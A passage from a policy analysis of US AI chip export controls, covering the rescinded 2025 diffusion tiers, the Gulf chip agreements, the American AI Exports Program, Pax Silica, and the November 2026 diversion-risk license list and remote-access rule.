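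Members of the European Parliament were more worried about the single market. Goods normally move from Germany to Poland without customs checks, but under the US rule a German company moving H100s to a Polish data center would have needed an American license or exception. In a formal question to the Commission, which Parliament debated in February 2025, members said the tiers divided the union and endangered its common approach to AI. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported concern that the rule could derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents the technology industry, objected that the rule treated both EU members and NATO allies unequally.

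In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, the Polish foreign policy institute PISM warned that the rule might set back Poland's digital strategy for 2035, and that middle-tier countries might have to import the most advanced AI models instead of developing them. It also expected companies from favored countries to build fewer data centers in countries like Poland.

Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association both had sales to lose under the rule. Both protested it, and Nvidia called it "sweeping overreach", according to eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden's AI chip sales restrictions*.

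Oracle, the American software and cloud company, planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. Harithas calculated that this would probably exceed the limit of 7 percent of a company's computing power in any one middle-tier country. One of Oracle's executive vice presidents published three blog posts against the rule between December 2024 and February 2025.

Harithas judged that Malaysia stood to lose more than any other country. Its data centers had a capacity of about 100 megawatts in 2023 and were forecast to reach 3,500 by 2027. India had about 3,000 megawatts planned, and a company was proposing a single 4,750-megawatt campus in Brazil. Harithas expected some of this business to move to favored countries, above all Australia.

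BIS had justified a worldwide license requirement partly by citing reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. The rule's defenders replied that it could not address much of this problem without restricting Malaysia's growth. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was on course to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, or about 18 percent of the forecast capacity.

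Officials answered in general terms that the rule balanced security against sharing the technology. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said it took account of allies' wish to benefit from AI, and Sullivan said it gave other governments and industry greater clarity. The White House argued that the United States must not "offshore" the technology. It also argued that the United States needed to work with foreign governments on security and trust standards as they built up their AI industries, but it did not explain why Portugal needed such standards more than Spain did.

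Others said the rule would affect few countries in practice, since more than three quarters of the world's AI data center capacity was already in the United States and the favored countries. Harithas accepted the figure but thought the argument ignored the plans of countries like Malaysia and India. The argument also doesn't answer objections about unequal treatment, such as Poland's, which concerned its status as well as its access to chips.

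In early 2025 there was not much threat of excluded countries turning to Huawei, though some critics feared it. Harithas put Huawei's chips one or two generations behind Nvidia's and cited a projection that China would make 1.8 million of the leading Huawei models by the end of the year, while American companies installed 14.3 million AI chips at home. Harithas was more concerned that middle-tier countries would slowly build their own alternatives, drawing on open models, many of them Chinese.

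### From announcement to repeal

The Trump administration sided with the critics. On May 13, 2025, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies, and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". According to Brussels Report, a Commission spokesperson welcomed the decision and repeated the point about downgrading almost word for word.

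"Downgrading" was accurate for countries such as Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore, whose companies could buy H100s without an American license before the rule but faced caps under it. The word was less accurate for the Gulf and Central Asia, where every purchase had required a license since 2023. Harithas thought some of these countries would gain because they could now receive small orders without a license. The United Arab Emirates also seemed to be in a good position to get its companies validated.

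BIS objected to the effects of ranking countries. It did not argue that it had misjudged Poland's export controls, or propose a better way to judge them. Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" but did not explain how a country could earn that trust.

Kessler told enforcement officials to ignore the rule, but the announcement did not repeal it. BIS said it would later publish a formal rescission and a replacement. Commerce had put out two versions of the press release, one saying that it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. The tiers stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

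When BIS wrote the tiers, it moved the 2023 license requirement for companies headquartered in embargoed countries into a section that the new rule rewrote, but only for the most powerful chips. According to Holland & Knight, after BIS stopped enforcing the rule, companies asked whether the older requirement had also lapsed. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it still applied. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* explained that non-enforcement had in effect restored the earlier rule.

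The replacement was slow to appear. In the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS said it planned to rescind portions of the old rule and issue a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

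Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether Commerce could drop the tiers in this way. US agencies must send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and Congress then has a set period to strike them down by a special procedure. Commerce argued that the press release was only a first step and therefore not a rule.

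GAO's decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026) concluded that the planned rescission did not yet count as a rule because it was unfinished. The order not to enforce the tiers did count, because it was final and applied to everyone, so Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. Commerce told GAO that the tiers would remain in the regulations until it completed the formal process.

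Commerce completed the withdrawal on November 19, 2026, in the rule on remote access to chips. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed most of the January 2025 rule, including several license exceptions and the control on model weights. It returned the license requirement to the 2023 country groups and added five countries where it saw a risk of diversion.

BIS kept two parts of the old rule, the exception for chips shipped for manufacturing, testing or storage and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. An H100 made in Taiwan and sold to a Polish company therefore remains subject to US export rules, although Poland is no longer on any list that requires a license for it. BIS could later require a license without first extending its jurisdiction.

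## Chip access negotiated government by government

In May 2025, the same week Commerce abandoned the tiers, President Trump was in the Gulf agreeing to sell AI chips on terms negotiated with each government. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, calls this approach "compute diplomacy" and says it took firm shape after that visit, which produced multibillion-dollar agreements on AI infrastructure. The number of chips a country's companies could buy, which its government could look up under the tiers, now depended on the buyer, the safeguards the buyer accepted and, often, how much the government promised to invest in the United States.

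### The Gulf agreements of May 2025

The agreement with the United Arab Emirates included plans for a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi, which would have more capacity than the forecast for all of Malaysia's data centers in 2027. The White House said at the time that the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also said the UAE would bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States, with strong protections against diversion. The White House did not name the Emirati laws that would have to change.

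The promise on diversion concerns export control enforcement, the first of the three things a country can be judged on. The White House mentioned no promise about how the UAE would supervise AI development.

Both Gulf governments also made large investment pledges. Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion during Trump's visit. The UAE committed about $1.4 trillion to American energy and AI projects over ten years, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). That would be roughly a quarter of the country's annual output each year, so the final sum may well be smaller.

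### The approvals for G42 and Humain

Approval for the chips took longer. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The day before, the Saudi crown prince had told Trump at the White House that the kingdom would raise its pledge to almost $1 trillion.

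A GB300 performs at least 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of at least 36,000. Each company's 35,000 chips therefore came to at least 1.26 billion TPP, equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. The January 2025 rule allocated 790 million TPP to the entire UAE.

The US Commerce Department announced the number of chips but not the detailed conditions. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says only that both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will monitor them. BIS was still discussing the requirements with the companies when the department announced the approvals.

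These conditions applied to companies and mostly concerned data center security. At least one government, Saudi Arabia's, also had to give assurances before the country could buy advanced chips, according to a US government document cited by Alper and Nellis in Reuters in March 2026. The contents of those assurances are not public. Commerce has said nothing about the approvals to suggest that either government had to adopt rules on testing or releasing AI models.

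In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said Washington was working closely with the UAE through a joint group called the AI Acceleration Partnership, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). Washington promoted the UAE to Country Group A:5 a month later.

### What G42 had already given up

G42 had started cutting its ties to China long before the approvals. It had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies, and American officials worried that US technology would reach China through it. In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Its investment arm sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, soon afterwards.

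Varma writes in *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* that Microsoft said in 2024 it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. The approval for 35,000 GB300s followed in late 2025. Fudan University lists removing Huawei equipment among the conditions the UAE accepted.

G42's case is probably the best evidence that bargaining over chips can get results. The company gave up suppliers and investments, and an inspector can check whether a data center still contains Huawei equipment. But these changes were G42's own purchasing and investment decisions, and did not require a new Emirati law or a better customs service.

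G42 is also unusual because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. American officials negotiating with the company were therefore dealing with part of the government as well. A cloud company in Warsaw could promise to replace its Huawei equipment, but it could not make commitments for the Polish state.

### The draft rule of March 2026

In early March 2026, reporters learned that Commerce had drafted a rule that would have applied something like the Gulf method worldwide. Commerce confirmed on social media that it was discussing how to formalize the approach behind its "historic Middle East agreements".

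The draft would have required permission to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere, with stricter conditions for larger numbers of chips. Reuters and Bloomberg described the steps differently. The table uses Bloomberg's version, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*.

| Number of chips | Reuters | Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 1,000 | Possible license requirement, with an exemption if the seller monitors the chips and the buyer uses software that prevents clustering | Simplified review and possible exemptions |
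| Up to 100,000 | Government assurances | Clearance before applying for a license, disclosure of business activities, possible inspections |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials as well | Same as the row above |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centers or security guarantees | An agreement between governments, with both security assurances and investment in American AI |

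Bloomberg's figures refer to GB300s operated by one company in one country. Reuters did not specify the chip or say how officials would count.

Suppose the Polish company from the earlier example now wanted 20,000 GB300s. In Reuters' version, it would have needed the Polish government to give assurances to Washington. In Bloomberg's version, the company could have dealt directly with Commerce, though it might have had to admit inspectors. Reuters' version would have required far more governments to negotiate, because many companies want a few thousand chips and very few want 200,000.

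The accounts also differ on investment. Bloomberg described it as an addition to security assurances, while Reuters' wording suggests that a government could have offered either one. The reporters may have seen different versions of the draft, or the draft may have been unclear.

The software condition for small orders would have stopped buyers from combining many exempt orders into one big cluster to train a large model. Such training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly.

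Tom's Hardware called the draft considerably stricter than the January 2025 rule, which is right for the 18 favored places but less clear for countries like Poland. The old exception for small orders covered 26.9 million TPP a year, while 1,000 GB300s come to at least 36 million. More importantly, neither report mentioned a national cap, so with the right assurances, one Polish company might have bought more computing power than the old rule would have licensed to the whole country.

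### What the draft would have tested

Inspections and limits on clustering concern data center security and how the chips are used. The government assurances might have covered export control enforcement, but neither report specified what those assurances had to contain. None of the reported conditions required a country to supervise AI developers. The draft also did not cover model weights, which the January 2025 rule had restricted.

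Fudan University expected that companies above the first step would have to tell American officials who was renting their chips and describe the architecture of the models running on them. This requirement would have come closest to AI oversight, because officials would have been asking what the chips were for. But the information would have gone to Washington, and the host government would not have needed its own regulator. Fudan University saw the inspections as a challenge to host countries' sovereignty that would turn their data centers into something like American enclaves.

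Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, thought the rule could help prevent diversion to China. But he told Reuters that the license requirements were too broad and that their worldwide reach raised concerns that the administration wanted to use them as "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security".

The draft also had opponents inside the government. A White House official told Axios that it did not reflect the president's position on export controls or the administration's wish to encourage exports of American AI. Commerce withdrew it on March 13. An administration official then called the discussions preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), although the draft had already reached White House review.

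### The American AI Exports Program

Three days after withdrawing the draft, Commerce announced the next phase of the American AI Exports Program, which began with an executive order in July 2025. Under the program, groups of companies put together complete packages of AI technology, and American diplomats market them abroad.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each consortium's package to include hardware, data systems, AI models, cybersecurity and applications. An American company must lead the consortium. At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States, and Americans must normally own at least 51 percent of any company that owns the models. The consortium can't include companies based in or controlled from a "country of concern", even as subcontractors or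 local partners.

A selected group may get help from American diplomats, referrals for government financing and faster review of its export license applications. Selection does not guarantee a license, so a package that includes AI chips for Saudi Arabia still needs BIS approval.

The program requires very little of the buyer's government, which does not have to sign anything, pass a law or admit an inspector to be offered a package. The ban on certain local partners affects it indirectly, since a Chinese-owned telecom company could not help install the system. Each group must also describe its security measures and the American or comparable standards they meet. These conditions concern the security of the product, not the buyer country's export controls or AI oversight.

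One criterion may work against countries that are already reliable partners. Commerce said a proposal would generally have a stronger case in markets where American support could influence a choice between American technology and that of a country of concern. A government openly considering Huawei fits this description better than one that ruled it out years ago. The effect may be small, because Commerce can choose any market that serves the national interest and most groups will probably want to sell in many countries.

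Companies submitted 78 applications by the end-of-June 2026 deadline. *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (IANS, 2026) reported that on November 16 Commerce selected 33 groups led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM. By then Commerce called the program the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "super intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) noted that a second phase would open on November 30 for companies with a specific deal in mind. These companies don't need to offer a complete package.

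Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the program for economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If a deal would go ahead without the program, official support gives Washington little leverage to seek better safeguards from the buyer's government.

### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the founding declaration. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, and the European Commission signed for the EU in June. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August.

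The declaration in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) is mostly about economic cooperation, but two passages bear on chip access. In one, a mild commitment on export control enforcement, the signatories "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce their policies for protecting sensitive technology. In the other, they say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. This comes close to offering chips as a reward for being trusted, but the declaration sets no criteria for trust and promises no number of chips.

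The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policy. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, reports similar criticism, along with complaints that the initiative lacks focus and leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico.

A second document, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists "pro-innovation regulation" as its first priority. The 35 countries that had signed it by August 2026 support rules that advance innovation and investment and help companies to "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems".

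This is the only term on a country's AI rules in any of these arrangements, and it appears to favor lighter regulation. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarized it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. That summary is stronger than the text, which does not mention strict rules and would allow a country to require safety tests. But according to New India Abroad, Helberg has said the United States will use Pax Silica to promote a pro-innovation approach and resist the reach of "burdensome regulations" across borders. A government hoping to please Washington would therefore have little reason to think stricter AI oversight would help.

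On November 15, 2026, ten members signed a more detailed text, the San Francisco Declaration. It describes the kinds of technology and infrastructure that members should protect and calls for stronger enforcement of national policies against improper access to them. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), it also proposes five working groups, including one on pro-innovation policy and one on security. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the declaration does not specify how governments will carry out these commitments or how the public can evaluate the results.

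The State Department has also offered up to $50 million for a cargo verification system that could help with enforcement. The system would start in Panama, compare customs declarations with shipping records, and direct inspectors to suspicious shipments. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had found no evidence that anyone had won the contract.

Membership has not guaranteed easier access to chips. Singapore was a founding member and signed the San Francisco Declaration. Four days later, BIS added it to the list of countries that need a license for AI chips because of the risk of diversion. The State Department can welcome a country as a trusted partner while BIS worries about smuggling there, and the BIS list governs chip sales.

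### The case for and against bargaining

Negotiators can fit the terms to each buyer, which the uniform allocation of January 2025 did not allow. They can ask about the risk that worries them most, such as G42's ties to Huawei, without having to write a rule that also suits a hospital in Portugal.

A promise about a particular data center is also easier to check than a promise about a country's laws. Nvidia typically installs GB300s in racks of 72, so 35,000 of them fill fewer than 500 racks. An inspector with a list of serial numbers could check them all in a reasonable time. But the inspector could not see who was using the chips remotely, so BIS would also need reliable information about customers.

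Bargaining can also continue after the first sale. A company that wants another 35,000 chips next year has a reason to follow the rules this year. The tiers offered a similar incentive through validated status, but they fixed the quantities through 2027 before anyone knew how many chips a leading data center would need by then.

These advantages mostly concern the security of individual sites. They are less helpful for judging a national system, because a government can protect one showcase campus well while its ports remain easy to smuggle through.

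Including investment in the bargain makes it harder to trust. Khan worried about leverage over allies, but a second danger is that governments could offer money instead of security. How serious this would have been under the draft depends on which news report was right. If a government had to provide both assurances and investment, as Bloomberg reported, it could not have bought an exemption from the security terms, though countries without large sums to invest would have struggled to qualify. If either was enough, a rich government could have invested instead of meeting the security terms.

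No public evidence shows that the UAE or Saudi Arabia got weaker safeguards in exchange for investment. But the United States was negotiating security terms with governments that had promised it very large investments, and BIS listed Emirati investment among its reasons for promoting the UAE in July 2026. The same administration would also have to decide whether to cut off their chip supply if something went wrong. An outside assessor with no stake in the investments could have made the security findings more credible, but Commerce has not said that it used one.

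The secrecy also limits what other countries can learn from these deals. Officials in Warsaw or Nairobi who wanted the same terms as the UAE could easily find out how much it had promised to invest, but not which security measures G42 had to take or exactly what the Emirati government had agreed to enforce.

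## The November 2026 license list for countries with diversion risk

The Gulf governments negotiated access to more AI chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tightened export controls on five other countries. Since November 19, 2026, sellers have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there.

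The rule also now requires a license for chips sent to a data center in any foreign country if the data center will supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Because of an executive order, the rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI.

### New terms for buyers in the five countries

Until the rule took effect, a Malaysian cloud company could order 20,000 H100s without American permission. Now its supplier must apply for a license. The requirement also covers transfers inside the country, so the Malaysian company would need a license to sell some of its chips to another local company.

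BIS exempted buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States. The seller has to report these sales, according to Morrison Foerster. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia, while Malaysian, Japanese and German competitors there need licenses for the same chips.

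BIS seems to be at least as worried about the buyers as about Malaysian customs officers, since this exemption covers chips that pass through the same ports on their way to American-owned data centers. BIS can also punish an American parent company much more easily than a Malaysian one. The exemption will probably send more business to American cloud companies, as Harithas had expected the January 2025 security conditions to do.

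The list also affects companies that design chips. A factory has to presume that any advanced processor it makes is a controlled AI chip unless there is an approved way to show otherwise. BIS has removed some of those ways for designers in places that need a license for AI chips, so a start-up in Singapore may find it harder to get an advanced chip manufactured, even if the chip has nothing to do with AI.

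### How BIS chose the countries

BIS described the five countries' diversion risk as "higher-than-normal" in the rule's opening summary and as "unacceptable" a few pages later. "Higher-than-normal" is relative to other countries, while "unacceptable" means the risk is over a limit, so a country could meet either description without meeting the other.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), an article on a small news site, criticizes BIS for not giving evidence for each country. It notes that Singapore is a technology distribution center and that Malaysia and Thailand have complex electronics industries, but that these facts don't show that a government tolerates diversion.

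Trade volume makes the comparison harder. Suppose smugglers divert 1 percent of the chips that reach Singapore and 10 percent of those that reach a much smaller market. Singapore could have the better customs service and still account for far more diverted chips. If BIS wants to keep chips from China, it has good reason to care about the total. But a government that wants to improve its enforcement needs to know whether BIS is judging the total or the rate, because a growing trading hub can reduce its rate while its total rises.

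Brazil's inclusion is the hardest to explain from public information. The other four countries are neighbors in Southeast Asia, and officials and analysts had worried about diversion there for years. Brazil has large data center plans, but so do many countries that BIS left off the list.

BIS may have good evidence that it can't publish, such as intelligence or material from open investigations. The rule came out while US officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company. They suspect it of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to McQue (2026) in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. But that case probably didn't prompt the whole rule. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had already reported in August that officials were working on the remote access part.

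### License reviews and the way off the list

The effect of the new requirement depends on how officials review applications. In 2023, BIS presumed approval for much of the Gulf and Central Asia. In its list of the November rule's main changes, BIS said it would review applications under the data center control case by case, but the list includes no review policy for the five countries.

Under a presumption of approval, a Malaysian data center operator with loans to repay could plan on getting its chips after some paperwork and delay. Case-by-case review would make it harder to promise lenders or customers that the chips would arrive at all.

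The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, but doesn't need the agreement of either. In the summary, BIS describes no corresponding way to remove countries.

BIS can remove a country from the list by amending the regulation. The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce used its powers under a 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice. Comments are open until January 19, 2027, and BIS could change the list in response. A listed government can comment, but it would have to guess what evidence BIS has against it.

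### The warning to countries that "tolerate evasion"

BIS also addressed countries that are not on the list. It said Commerce would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and would consider several penalties for them:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new license requirements for AI chips
- a lower status in the US export control system

Foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion could face temporary export bans or be added to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license to receive American goods.

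The import restrictions could be the most serious penalty for a country that buys few AI chips. Malaysia might accept having fewer H100s, but losing sales of its own goods in the United States would hurt companies and workers that don't use the chips. A lower status could also reduce a country's access to many other goods. Singapore, for example, has long been in Country Group A:6, which gives its buyers easier access to certain military and dual-use goods, and it could lose that status over its handling of AI chips.

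"Tolerate" suggests a government that knows about evasion and lets it happen. A poor country with 20 trained inspectors might want to stop evasion and still fail. Unless Commerce distinguishes unwilling governments from those that lack the means, it could punish a government for lacking staff, when training and money would do more good.

Commerce is also asking governments to help enforce an American rule that may have no equivalent in their own law. A Thai data center that rents 2,000 chips to a Chinese company may be doing nothing illegal in Thailand, yet the Thai government could face penalties for a rental its officials have no power to stop. To be safe, it might have to pass a law giving them that power, though BIS did not require any particular law.

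### Data centers that serve companies from embargoed countries

Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a license to obtain AI chips wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). But they could still rent them, because BIS did not count rentals as exports, a position it took in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

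The new control applies once a data center supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China. That threshold equals about 760 H100s, or at most 333 of the newer GB300s, which would fill fewer than five racks.

This is a small amount of computing power for training. At 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the January 2025 rule's threshold for the most advanced models. But BIS is also concerned about companies running advanced models for military or intelligence work, including cyber-espionage and weapons development, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

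BIS counts linked data centers together. Morrison Foerster explains that these are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator with several sites may therefore want to keep the computing it supplies to Chinese customers separate from the rest.

The control can apply at three points. At the time of sale, the seller needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data center supplying more than the threshold. Under US export rules, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking. After the sale, a data center that takes on such customers needs a license even if the chips don't move. Finally, data centers that were already serving such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue.

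The license requirement has an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. ByteDance could rent thousands of chips in Malaysia to recommend TikTok videos without the data center needing a license, but the data center would need one if ByteDance used the chips to train a general-purpose model. Because the same chips can do both, the data center's owner has to know what the customer uses them for as well as who the customer is.

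The table shows how the country list and the data center control interact. In each case, a company buys 2,000 H100s, or about 32 million TPP, and rents them all out for AI training.

| Buyer and location | Customers | License because of the country? | License because of the customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Local | Yes | No |
| American company in Malaysia | Local | No, but the seller must report | No |
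| American company in Malaysia | A Chinese AI developer | No, but the seller must report | Yes |
| German company in Germany | A Chinese AI developer | No | Yes |
| German company in Brazil | Local | Yes | No |

The data center control already covers rentals in Malaysia and Brazil, but it depends on what the seller knows. If a buyer lies convincingly about its customers or plans to resell the chips, the seller may have no reason to apply for a license. The country list requires the seller to apply anyway, so BIS can review the buyer before the chips leave.

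### Whether BIS had the power to do this

BIS used its existing powers to control remote access, though many people thought it needed a new law to do so. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS that authority, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains.

It did this by regulating the chips used to provide the service. This is easiest to defend when the seller knows from the start who will use the chips, since BIS has long controlled exports based on their end use. It is harder to defend when a data center bought its chips legally and only later found a Chinese customer. BIS requires a license for that change of use, even though no chip crosses a border or changes owners at that point.

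Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data center projects with Chinese customers "significant but contestable". Companies had reason to think that renting to these customers was allowed, given the position BIS took in 2009 and 2014. If BIS counted those rentals as evidence of diversion risk when it chose the five countries, it may have penalized governments for allowing something that American rules also allowed.

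### How many chips have been diverted

Nobody has a reliable count of diverted chips, because the people who divert them hide the sales. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to infer these numbers from indirect public evidence, such as press reports about smuggling.

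If the median is about right, smugglers moved nearly three times as many chips in one year as the 50,000 H100s that the January 2025 rule would have licensed to a middle-tier country over three years, though not all the smuggled chips would have been H100s. At the low end, the smuggled chips would fit in one moderately large data center.

The estimate covers chips that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. A national total for China doesn't show whether more chips are diverted through Thailand than through Brazil. To find out whether the new list works, BIS would need estimates for each country from before and after November 2026. The 2024 figure is so uncertain that smuggling could fall by half without anyone outside the government being able to tell.

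### The list as a judgment of national enforcement

The list comes closer than the January 2025 tiers to judging countries on a single criterion. Diversion risk depends mostly on how well a country enforces export controls, and partly on who is buying. AI oversight doesn't affect it. Singapore helped found the international network of AI safety institutes, but BIS would have worried just as much about smuggling there even if Singapore had also had the world's strictest AI law.

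As a certification, however, the list is strong only in its consequence, which is that a listed country's companies need licenses they did not need before. The standard for listing is only a phrase about risk, and the finding consists only of the country's name. No independent body assesses the countries. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, and the Secretary's administration is also negotiating trade and investment with many of the same governments.

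The list also differs from certification in that a government can earn only a return to the access it had before. This can still be a strong incentive, since governments often work harder to keep what their companies already have than to gain something new. Washington also does not have to offer anyone extra chips.

The incentive to reform may be strongest for countries that are not on the list. The Philippines, for example, has seen its neighbors listed and has a reason to act before Commerce considers adding it. Malaysia has already lost access and needs to know which reforms would restore it.

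### The government's case and its critics

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule brought controls on remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipments. This is a strong argument for the data center control, because if it is dangerous for a Chinese company to own 10,000 H100s in Malaysia, renting them is probably not much safer. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, supported the rule for this reason in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

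The government can also argue that a list of five countries is more precise than a worldwide license requirement. Poland and Portugal, which faced caps under the tiers, need no license for chips used by ordinary local customers. Commerce can add a country when the risk rises, without ranking every other country.

The argument is somewhat weaker now that BIS considers sales of H200-class chips to China case by case. A Malaysian official could fairly ask why Malaysia should police remote access to chips that the United States might sell directly to the same Chinese company. BIS can answer that a license lets it choose the buyer and set conditions, and that the newest chips are much more powerful than the H200. But the Institute for Security and Technology thinks the H200 policy creates ambiguity and enforcement problems.

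Other critics worry about how much depends on one official. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, writes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has "wide discretion" over which buyers will face more safeguards. This discretion helps when smugglers move quickly to a new country, but it also makes it easier to threaten a listing during a trade dispute unrelated to chips. Without a published standard, outsiders would struggle to tell when this had happened.

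The rule's authorship has also raised doubts. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. This doesn't make the rule wrong, but the BIS specialists who license chips and investigate diversion will have to make it work.

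Bureaucracy Times asks whether more licensing will help as much as better enforcement of the earlier controls. A license application names the buyer, but someone still has to check that the company is real, that the chips are where it says they are, and that its customers are who they claim to be. If BIS lacks the staff to do this in Malaysia, requiring more licenses may only produce more false statements.

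Chip sellers and data centers will do much of the checking, which requires them to trace who owns their customers. They will need advice on difficult cases, such as a Singaporean start-up with Chinese investors. A week before the rule came out, Powers (2026) warned in *Mind the Gap* that Commerce was emphasizing enforcement more and engaging less with industry.

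## Whether importing countries change their laws to gain access

Malaysia tightened its rules before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put it on the November 2026 list. Since July 2025, anyone exporting American AI chips from Malaysia has needed a Malaysian permit. Other governments have also changed their export controls around the time the United States was changing its treatment of them, and some of these cases are old enough to show whether better access followed.

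If a government passes a law soon after an American threat, the timing suggests that the threat had an effect but doesn't prove it, because the government may have planned the law anyway. The type of change also matters, since officials may never enforce a new law, and a minister's promise may never become law.

| Country | American move | The country's move | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
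| United Arab Emirates | February 2007: BIS proposes a country group for diversion risks | August 2007: national export control law | BIS never creates the group |
| Malaysia | 2007 proposal and diplomatic pressure | 2010: Strategic Trade Act | No better country group |
| India | November 2010: promise to back India's entry into the export control regimes | 2005 to 2018: new laws, longer control lists, entry into three regimes | August 2018: Country Group A:5 |
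| Malaysia | Early July 2025: reports of a draft US restriction | July 14, 2025: permit rule for American AI chips | November 2026: BIS requires licenses |
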